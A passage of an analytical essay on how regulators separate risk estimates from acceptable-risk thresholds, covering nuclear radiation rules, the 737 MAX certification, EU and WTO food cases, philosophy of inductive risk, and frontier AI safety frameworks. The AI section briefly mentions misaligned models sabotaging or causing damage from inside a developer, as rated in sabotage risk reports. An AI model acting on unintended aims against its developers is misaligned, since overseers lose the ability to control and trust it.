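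HSE later extended the scheme to other industries. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that more than 150 responses to a consultation were mostly favourable, and that nobody identified an area where the proposed criteria would cause difficulties. In the United States, by contrast, the NRC has proposed dropping a similar phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). The proposal would keep the dose limits, which rest on a disputed model of harm at low doses.

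### One in a billion

Aviation's best-known threshold applies to failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. Koessler and colleagues cite 1988 guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, under which the probability of such a failure should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

Regulators derived the figure from past accidents. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a total of 1 in 10 million for all system failures. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the total equally among them:

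1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The regulators acknowledged that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such failures could meet the threshold for each one and still be three times as dangerous as intended.

No manufacturer can test a system for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of individual parts. They also classify each failure by severity, which determines the threshold. A "hazardous" failure may occur at most once in 10 million hours, and a "major" failure at most once in 100,000 hours. A major failure adds to the crew's workload but leaves them able to cope.

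This classification mattered for the Boeing 737 MAX, whose new MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The one-in-a-billion threshold for catastrophic failures therefore did not apply, and the failure was allowed to be 10,000 times as frequent. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out Boeing's design, in which one faulty sensor could activate the software, because the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

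Boeing had evidence against its assumption about pilots. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly set off the software while other alarms distracted the crews. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

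The FAA should have caught the error, but American law lets it delegate much of its checking to employees of the manufacturer. Boeing therefore employed both the engineers who assessed the design and many of the people who approved their work for the government. In 2019, an international panel of regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plan for certifying it. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

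Delegating certification work to Boeing employees does not by itself explain the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had relied on company employees for decades while flying became much safer, and they know the designs better than any outside inspector could. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That decision was a judgement about how much risk to accept in the meantime. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

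In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf. Before it delegates the checking of critical features, it must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

### Advice and decision in European food law

European food law assigns risk assessment and risk management to separate institutions. During the BSE (mad cow disease) crisis of the 1990s, many Europeans concluded that officials had let the beef trade's interests influence the scientific advice. A 2002 law created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks. The European Commission proposes how to manage them and usually decides together with a committee of national governments. They must take EFSA's opinion into account, but may also consider other legitimate factors, such as tradition or the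 practicality of controls, and may take precautions when the science is uncertain.

The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows how the EU separates assessing risk from deciding what to allow. Manufacturers submitted studies, authorities in four countries drafted an assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed it. In July 2023 EFSA reported some gaps in the data but no critical areas of concern. National governments voted twice but did not reach a sufficient majority for or against renewing the approval, and the European Commission then renewed it for ten years. Having a separate scientific agency did not settle the controversy, but it made clear that the final decision was the Commission's.

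Politicians can also be stricter than their advisers. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although a scientific committee had concluded that the evidence did not justify one. The court held that scientists have no democratic mandate, so their advice cannot bind the institutions that do. But an institution that departs from the advice must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The EPA Administrator has a similar duty under the Clean Air Act.

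### Hormones and salmon at the World Trade Organization

Food rules can also be a disguised way to keep out foreign competitors. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in force since 1995, is meant to prevent this. Each state may choose its own level of protection, but must base its measures on a risk assessment. A state that lacks enough evidence may act provisionally while it looks for more.

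The European Community tested this rule by banning meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. The panel that first heard the case strictly separated risk assessment from risk management. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading because the treaty never mentions risk management. It held that a risk assessment may cover risks that arise in everyday life, such as farmers misusing the hormones, as well as risks measurable in a laboratory. It also held that a government may rely on the views of a respected minority of scientists.

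The Community lost anyway, because its studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer in general but did not examine the residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert had estimated that one in every million women would get breast cancer from eating such meat. The Appellate Body gave this estimate little weight because it did not come from specific research on the question. The Community nevertheless kept its ban, and the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs in 1999.

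Australia banned uncooked Canadian salmon to keep fish diseases out of its waters. In October 1998, the Appellate Body confirmed that Australia alone could choose its level of protection, even zero risk. But the risk assessment had to evaluate how likely the diseases were to arrive and spread, and the Australian report did little more than show that this was possible. Australia also admitted herring for bait and live ornamental fish, which posed at least as great a risk as the salmon. The treaty forbids such differences in treatment if they are arbitrary and restrict trade. A draft of the report had recommended letting in some salmon under certain conditions, and the judges counted the unexplained reversal in the final version against Australia.

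Under the salmon ruling, judges may also infer a state's level of protection from the measures it actually applies if the state describes that level too vaguely. An engineer could similarly work out the risk a regulator tolerates from the braking rates it chose for RSS.

### Separate institutions or separate functions?

The table compares the roles in five regimes. Companies also supply much of the evidence for national food rules, including those the WTO reviews.

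| Regime | Who sets the threshold | Who produces the estimate | Who verifies it | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | NRC commissioners | Plant operator | NRC staff, with the Advisory Committee | Congress and the courts |
| Nuclear power, Britain | The regulator, through published limits and case-by-case judgements | Plant operator | The same regulator | Parliament and the courts |
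| Airliners, United States | FAA | Manufacturer | FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | Congress and the courts; foreign regulators in their own airspace |
| Pesticides, European Union | Commission and national governments | National authorities, from company studies | EFSA | A large enough majority of governments; EU courts |
| Food under WTO rules | Each state | The state, or a body whose assessment it adopts | WTO judges, if another state complains | Nobody directly, but the WTO can authorise retaliation |

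In the nuclear and aviation regimes, the body that sets the threshold must also verify the estimate. The NRC separates the two functions by publishing its goals in advance and having a standing committee comment on the staff's work. The Red Book recommended a similar arrangement for chemicals. This arrangement did not prevent confusion in the failed attempt to define a large release, but the staff found that problem themselves, and the commissioners could correct it without another institution's consent.

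The arrangement that failed with the 737 MAX combined the roles of evaluator and verifier. A separate body to set thresholds would not have helped, because nobody disputed the one-in-a-billion threshold. The FAA needed people outside Boeing with the time and knowledge to question the assumption that a confused crew would react in a few seconds. This failure is a reason to worry about the NRC's plan to let operators change their own methods, although the validation requirements may prove strict enough.

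The case for separating an industry's regulators from its promoters is stronger. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until a 1974 law split it up. The law created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in its own words had "only one mission", safety. Until the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the disaster partly on collusion between the regulator and the operator. The two countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of separating the two roles.

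Separating the assessors from the decision-makers, as the EU does, has the more modest benefit of making it harder to alter the science quietly to fit a decision. Politicians still have to choose, and EFSA depends on company data much as the FAA does. The Appellate Body's approach may be more practical than a rigid institutional boundary. It examines whether a measure has a rational relationship to a published assessment, and a court can apply that test whether or not the assessor and the decision-maker work for the same institution.

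## Can the technical side be kept free of value judgements?

A court can compare a government's measure with a published risk assessment, but the comparison means little if the government's preferences have already shaped the assessment. Separation assumes that someone can estimate a risk without deciding how much it matters. Philosophers of science have argued about that assumption since the 1950s, and their dispute helps distinguish the judgements scientists can leave to others from those they have to make themselves.

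### Who accepts the hypothesis?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethical judgements are part of scientific reasoning itself. Most people already agreed that scientists make such judgements when choosing what to study, but Rudner thought accepting a hypothesis also requires them. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, a tester should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

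Ordinary statistics involves the same choice, though there it looks like a convention. When no effect exists, a researcher who uses the 5% significance level will still report an effect one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook passage conceding that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will suit at most one of them. The scientist should instead tell both the probability that the batch is free of live virus and let each decide whether to use it.

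Suppose the probability of contamination is 1 in 1,000. If the vet thinks a bad dose would do 50 times as much harm as a good dose does good, vaccinating the monkeys is worthwhile when the probability is below 1 in 51, so the vet goes ahead. If the physician puts the ratio for children at 10,000, the probability would have to be below 1 in 10,001, so the physician refuses. They disagree just as Aldbrook and Fenby did about the same bridge. Jeffrey's proposal fully separates estimates from thresholds.

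Rudner had already considered and rejected this move in 1953. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 1,000 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1 in 1,000, and accepting that hypothesis also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any other hypotheses. He admitted that his own view faced great, perhaps fatal, difficulties. It required a satisfactory theory of probability, it would be hard to apply, and it did not resemble science as people know it, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving their probability.

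Jeffrey's logical argument is stronger than Rudner's. Someone can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a separate hypothesis about their own confidence, so Rudner's regress need not start. But Jeffrey assumes that the scientist already has a probability to report, whereas the toxicologists and engineers who estimate risks usually have to construct one.

### The choices that come before the number

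The philosopher Heather Douglas revived the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. In a 2000 paper, she argued that scientists run this risk when they draw conclusions and also earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and pick models.

Her main example was a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours three times between 1978 and 1990. They disagreed about many slides, and the last panel, which the paper industry had commissioned, found considerably fewer cancers than the earlier reviewers. Some slides were borderline. A pathologist could honestly call all of these malignant, which would overstate the danger of dioxin and burden industry, or call them all benign, which would understate the danger and expose the public. The final risk estimate depends on this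 choice, but readers cannot tell from the estimate which choice the pathologist made.

Jeffrey's answer works less well here. The pathologists could in principle assign a probability of cancer to every slide, and the statisticians could carry those probabilities through the calculation, but an assessment contains hundreds of such choices, and most scientists make them without noticing. In Douglas's view, values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but they may never count as evidence. A pathologist may be cautious about doubtful slides because missing a cancer would be worse than a false alarm, but may not ignore a clear tumour because a ban on dioxin would be expensive.

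*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that scientists can avoid these judgements by making their uncertainties explicit and wording their findings carefully. The pathologists could report that between 10 and 20 rats had cancer instead of reporting 14. If a scientist weakens a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, the chance of error is too small to need an ethical judgement. Betz gives the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports its findings with graded terms for likelihood and confidence.

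How far to hedge is still a choice, since a very wide range is unlikely to be wrong but gives a regulator almost no information. The form of the report also matters. In the IPCC's vocabulary, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "more likely than not" means more than 50%. A scientist who believes the probability is somewhere between 60% and 95% could overstate it with "likely" and understate it with "more likely than not". In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion on the grounds that advisers have to communicate in a form that policy-makers can use, and fitting their beliefs to that form can require a judgement about which mistake is worse.

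Even so, hedging can achieve most of the separation. Suppose engineers report that the yearly chance of a bridge collapse is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 20,000. Aldbrook can build without examining the assumptions behind either figure, because the whole range is below its limit of 1 in 10,000. Fenby's limit of 1 in 100,000 falls inside the range, so the limit alone does not settle whether Fenby can build. Its council also has to say whether the limit applies to the engineers' best estimate or to the top of their range. That decision belongs to the council because it is about how cautious to be.

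### Fifty deaths or none

Low-dose radiation is a real case in which the range of possible effects includes zero. Regulators in most countries use the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, under which the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose and is zero only at zero dose. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. In a passage that the NRC quotes, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, explains that the survivors' cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 100 millisieverts (mSv). Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. For comparison, an American receives about 3 mSv a year from natural sources.

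Suppose that 100 mSv causes a fatal cancer in 1% of people, a round figure close to what the survivors' data suggest, and that 100,000 people each receive 5 mSv. The expected number of deaths depends on how the analyst extends the line below 100 mSv.

| Assumption below 100 mSv | Risk to each person at 5 mSv | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Risk proportional to dose | 1 in 2,000 | 50 |
| Half as much risk per unit of dose | 1 in 4,000 | 25 |
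| No risk below a threshold of 10 mSv | none | 0 |

The second row reflects a common adjustment for the body's apparent ability to repair damage better at low doses. According to the NRC, the size of that adjustment is a matter of scientific judgement. Some scientists support a fourth possibility, hormesis, in which low doses are good for people and would reduce the number of deaths.

Counting cancer deaths cannot easily settle the matter. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, or 20,000 of these 100,000 people, and chance typically moves that total by about 126 in either direction. To have a good chance of detecting 50 extra deaths per 100,000, researchers would need about 10 million exposed people and 10 million unexposed people who were otherwise alike, including in how much they smoked.

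The NRC has been fairly open about its choice. When it last overhauled its radiation rules, in 1991, it acknowledged that effects at very low doses were "not firmly established" and adopted the linear model "as a policy matter" because nobody had shown that a safe dose exists. That policy puts the burden of proof on those who think low doses are harmless. In 2015, the agency received three petitions to drop the model, largely on the grounds of hormesis. It denied them in 2021, citing a lack of compelling evidence and the fact that none of the authoritative advisory bodies supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

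### The American reconsideration

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and the rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Like Britain's rule, ALARA requires operators to make reasonable efforts to reduce doses even below the legal limit. Trump told the agency to consider "determinate" limits instead, meaning fixed doses below which operators would not need to take further precautions. The order's stated aims included quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050.

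The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the NRC published its answer on 15 July 2026. The NRC kept the linear model because it had found no "consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative", and it concluded that the evidence does not support a purely determinate system. One review cited by the NRC found that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. The present limit for workers is 50 mSv a year, so even if a threshold exists, that limit would not be a safe dose.

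But the agency proposed to drop ALARA and replace it with a "graded approach", which would require particular precautions at set doses below the limit. It argued that operators had come to treat every possible dose reduction as compulsory, however small the benefit. Existing operators would not have to change their practices, and the agency estimated that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year.

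The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency confirmed the science while weakening the protection built on it. These positions are compatible, because a regulator can believe that every dose carries some risk and still decide that the last small reductions cost too much. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives the example of a ceiling of $5,200 for each person-rem avoided. A person-rem is a total dose of 10 mSv spread over any number of people. In the second row of the table, 10 mSv carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer, so the ceiling values preventing a death at about $10 million. In the first row, the same ceiling values it at about $5 million. To keep the higher value, a regulator switching from the second assumption to the first would have to double the ceiling.

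The NRC's description of its proposal is less convincing than its decision to keep the model. An NRC press release calls the new requirements "clearer, more objective". Fixed triggers are easier to apply consistently, but someone still has to choose the doses at which they apply, and that choice is no more objective than deciding what is reasonable. The agency also points out that the margin of error at low doses includes zero. But the margin also extends above the model's line, and a regulator who mentions only the lower end has made a judgement about which error to risk.

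The distinction between model and threshold held up fairly well under political pressure. The President could order the agency to reconsider the model, but the agency did not find a safe dose to suit the policy. Instead, it changed the rule about effort, which is a policy matter, and gave reasons that people can dispute. But the arrangement is fragile, because the same commissioners decide both the model and the threshold.

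Other participants want other bodies to judge the model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, asks for a scientific reassessment, with a deadline, of whether a threshold or hormetic model fits the evidence better. The CRCPD (2026), the association of state radiation regulators, says state regulators have no technical authority to judge the model. It wants any change to rest on recommendations from the congressionally chartered National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements. At a public meeting on the proposal, an NRC speaker said the council had not yet reached the point of recommending a change (American Nuclear Society, *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*).

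The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. The NRC's version of this change is still a proposal. The President's deadline for final rules was 23 November 2026, but a September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives a planned date of 17 February 2027 for this one.

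### Who decides what counts as science?

In his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, discussed questions that people can put to science but that science cannot answer. One was whether a low radiation dose of 1.5 mSv raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, as the linear model then predicted. Testing this directly would require about 8 billion mice. Measuring the frequency of a very rare reactor accident might mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to say where their knowledge stopped, and that beyond that point the public had a right to take part in the debate.

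Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubted that anyone could draw this line neutrally. In a 1987 article on contested boundaries in regulatory science and in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book on scientific advisers, she examined how American agencies, companies and scientists used terms such as "risk assessment", "science policy" and Weinberg's "trans-science". Whether a question is labelled science or policy determines whether scientists or officials decide it, so each group has a reason to prefer the label that leaves it in charge. When outside scientists called the EPA's choice of cancer model an error and the agency's staff called it a policy, they were also disputing who had the right to choose. Jasanoff found that scientific advice often worked best when agencies and their advisers negotiated the boundary case by case.

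Her account explains why roles that look separate on a diagram seldom stay separate in a real controversy. Some boundaries are still better than others. The NRC could have called the linear model a scientific finding in 1991, but it called it a policy. That let later critics argue directly about the burden of proof, which is more useful than arguing about whose scientists are better.

Agencies often have reasons to be less candid. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the law professor Wendy Wagner described these reasons and argued that American agencies presented policy choices about toxic chemicals as dictated by science, sometimes accidentally and sometimes deliberately. Courts tend to defer to an agency on technical questions and look harder at its policy reasoning, so an official is safer attributing a limit to the data than admitting to having chosen it. Politicians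 can also avoid blame for an unpopular rule by pointing to the experts. Similarly, people came to describe the first conformity factor for diesel cars as an allowance for instrument error, although most of it was a concession to manufacturers.

This makes separation look less likely to solve the problem. If a regime rewards officials for giving technical reasons, they have an incentive to hide the threshold inside the model, where neither voters nor judges will see it. Wagner proposed changing the incentives so that courts would favour agencies that said plainly where the science ended and the policy began.

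### Defaults and deliberation

The National Research Council returned to the subject several times after the Red Book. Its 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, criticised finishing the analysis before explaining it to the public. Analysts who work this way may answer a question that nobody affected by the risk was asking. The committee wanted scientists, officials and affected people to discuss at the start which harms to count, which options to compare and which assumptions to examine, and to revisit these choices as results came in.

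A comparison by the physicists Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson shows why the first discussion matters. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per thousand miners. The two measures diverged because each miner was producing far more coal. Both calculations are correct. A government interested in how many deaths the country's coal production causes might want the first and a miners' union might want the second, and an analyst could not decide which to use by collecting better data.

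Deliberation takes time, and well-funded groups can send more people to more meetings. Deliberation may also raise more concerns than any analyst could address in a single study. These problems are less serious when people deliberate once about a rule for many future cases than when they have to do so for every chemical.

A 2009 report, *Science and Decisions*, gave more attention to defaults, the assumptions that assessors use when they lack evidence for something more specific. The Red Book had already asked for written guidelines on defaults, but the 2009 committee found that the EPA also relied on some it had never written down. For example, if nobody had tested a chemical for some effect, the assessment often left that effect out, which in practice treated the risk as zero. The committee wanted the agency to state such assumptions openly, set a clear standard of evidence for departing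 from a default, and calculate how much each departure changed the estimate.

Defaults can become entrenched, because the evidence needed to replace one may be impossible to collect, as with low doses of radiation. Cautious defaults also compound. Suppose that a risk is the product of three independent, lognormally distributed quantities with similar spreads. If an assessor sets each one at a level exceeded only 5% of the time, the true product will exceed the estimate only about 0.2% of the time, which may be more caution than anyone wanted. A regulator can correct this by choosing the level of caution for the final estimate and working backwards to the inputs, much as building-code writers derive load factors from a target reliability.

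### A weaker separation

Jeffrey's proposal works for the last step, since a scientist can estimate a risk without deciding whether it is acceptable. It does not work for the earlier choices of data and model, at least when they are too numerous or too uncertain for anyone to attach a probability to each. For those choices, the public authority can set defaults before anyone knows which company or product they will favour. The evaluator then lists the choices that depend on caution as well as evidence, calculates the result with the defaults, and repeats the calculation with the plausible alternatives.

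Repeating the calculation makes the list manageable, because many disputed choices do not affect the decision. In the radiation example, an authority that tolerated a risk of 1 in 1,000 could allow a dose of 5 mSv under all three assumptions, so it would not need to settle the scientific dispute. At a limit of 1 in 3,000, the decision would depend on whether to halve the risk per unit of dose. At 1 in 10,000, the first two assumptions would both rule the dose out, and the decision would depend only on whether a threshold exists. The authority could then spend its time on that question, and if the evidence did not answer it, the authority would have to state how cautious it wanted to be.

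The evaluator should not be the only one to draw up the list of alternative models, since omitting a model can hide a choice as effectively as adopting one that suits the evaluator. A verifier can ask what is missing, but even a careful list covers only the possibilities that someone has thought of. Mobileye's original formula for following distances did not cover the case in which the rear car has the better brakes, so a regulator who tried every plausible braking rate in the formula would still have missed the collision that can occur in that case.

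## How do AI developers decide that a frontier model is safe enough?

Most developers of frontier AI decide mainly by testing what a model can do. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and use them as a stand-in for risk. The approach dates from 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account by someone who developed the idea with the evaluation organisation METR, describes the original purpose as giving companies a strong reason to build protections quickly. A company would declare that a model with certain dangerous abilities is not safe to train until certain protections are in place. This pledge doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the harm is.

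### From a test score to a release

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help criminals shut down hospitals by breaking into their computer networks. Its evaluators ask the model to break into 40 simulated networks. The model gets into 6 of them (15%) with one attempt at each, and 18 (45%) with ten. The company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can "reliably" break into such networks, which the evaluators take to mean at least 30% of them. The model is below this capability threshold with one attempt per network and above it with ten.

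Both counts are correct. Allowing ten attempts makes sense because real criminals can try again, but a failed attempt may alert the hospital, which is a reason to allow fewer. Research on hackers would help settle how many to allow. The choice also depends on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to restrict a harmless one.

Deciding when to stop testing involves a similar judgement. Evaluators search for the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, and another week of searching might raise the score. In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. It had also finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, so it extended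 the interval to six months to avoid rushing evaluators. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but it also doubles the time in which models can improve between them.

A risk model then connects the ability to the harm. Suppose that 500 criminal groups try to shut down a hospital each year and 2% succeed, which causes 10 shutdowns. The analysts assume that a fifth of the groups would turn to the new model, that it would raise their success rate to 5%, and that the developer's safeguards would stop two-thirds of them from using it. The number of additional shutdowns a year is:

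500 × 1/5 × (5% − 2%) × 1/3 = 1

If a public authority tolerated 1.5 additional shutdowns a year, the developer could release the model. If the safeguards stopped only a third of the groups, the estimate would be 2 additional shutdowns a year and the developer could not release it. Testers can measure how well safeguards resist the tricks people use today, but how much to allow for tricks nobody has invented yet is partly a choice about caution. The estimate also omits every route to harm the analysts did not think of, such as an attack on a company that supplies many hospitals. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

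Developers seldom have a public limit to compare their risk estimate with, so they decide how much risk is acceptable when they decide whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts draft a risk assessment. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, so the same two people approve the estimate and choose the threshold.

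A developer also accepts risk before it releases a model. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers this model too, because a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) could do damage from inside the company.

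### Compute, capability and risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold for AI. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order set one at 10²⁶ until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers can predict the amount of calculation before training begins, but it is only loosely related to harm, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only to decide which models need closer attention.

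Capability thresholds are closer to the harm, although the same ability is more dangerous where there are many willing attackers and poor defences. Risk thresholds refer to the harm itself, for example by limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit what the public cares about. They also let a regulator treat different dangers consistently. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biological weapons may unknowingly tolerate far more expected deaths from one than from the other. A company that has to set its risk limit before seeing the risk estimate has less opportunity to talk itself into accepting whatever the estimate turns out to be. It can also find cheaper ways to meet the limit as the technology changes.

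Koessler and colleagues think the strongest argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on terrorists and criminals, so neither has all the information needed for an estimate. A limit on estimated risk also rewards low estimates. A general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless effects, and someone has to decide which of them count. Finally, people disagree about how much to value a life and how cautious to be. Koessler and colleagues reply to this last objection that companies already settle these questions implicitly each time they release a model. That is a good reason to discuss thresholds openly, but it does not make the estimates more reliable.

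They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. In the hospital example, the analysts would ask how capable a model could be before it caused 1.5 additional shutdowns a year. Without safeguards, this would happen when the model raised the groups' success rate from 2% to 3.5%. The capability threshold should then be the test score that corresponds to a 3.5% success rate, though finding that score would require evidence on how well simulated break-ins predict real ones.

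Koessler and colleagues also recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. Exceeding one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically block the model's release. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way. But a company can override such a threshold whenever it is inconvenient. The approach would be safer if companies had to publish their reasons each time they did so.

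This advice assumed that capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. That difference has since narrowed because the tests have become less conclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". By August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the results to be informative. A capability threshold then also depends on expert judgement and loses much of its advantage over a risk threshold.

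### What the frameworks commit companies to

By June 2024, three companies had published policies with capability thresholds, and by December 2025, twelve had published safety frameworks. The table covers the original three. Anthropic's version took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. The other two are the versions in force when *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the industry's thresholds.

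| Framework | Example of a capability threshold | Severity of harm | Likelihood of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | For novel weapons, consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Words only: attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Automates whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
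| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Gives enough help with major cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Words only | Words only: "heightened risk" |

OpenAI's figures define how bad an outcome must be to count as severe, but they set no limit on how probable such an outcome can be. A company could comply with them whether it believed the yearly chance was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

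Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and others then checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

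Companies scored particularly low on setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none described how it had chosen its tolerance. xAI came closest to a numerical tolerance by defining a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but it gave no probability.

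The overall rankings deserve some caution. The study measured whether a document contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is wise or the company keeps it. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another assessment, which considered more than written frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The finding about risk tolerance is more reliable, since anyone can check whether a document states a probability.

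Stelling and colleagues scored an older version of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The new version requires a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. This brings Anthropic closer to judging risk directly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the greater transparency as an improvement but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

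These reports give their overall risk ratings in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later used nearly the same words, and in another assessment called the risk "very low, but higher than" before. In August 2026 the company raised its rating to "low", which Axios attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can follow the direction of change, but to compare the rating with a public limit, they would also need to know which probabilities each word covers, as they do with the IPCC's vocabulary.

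### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds relative to a chosen baseline. The hospital estimate measured marginal risk because it left out the 10 shutdowns that would happen anyway. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, since a developer should not be held responsible for crimes its model did not affect. But they note that the baseline is often unclear. It could be a world without AI, a world with competitors' models, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models.

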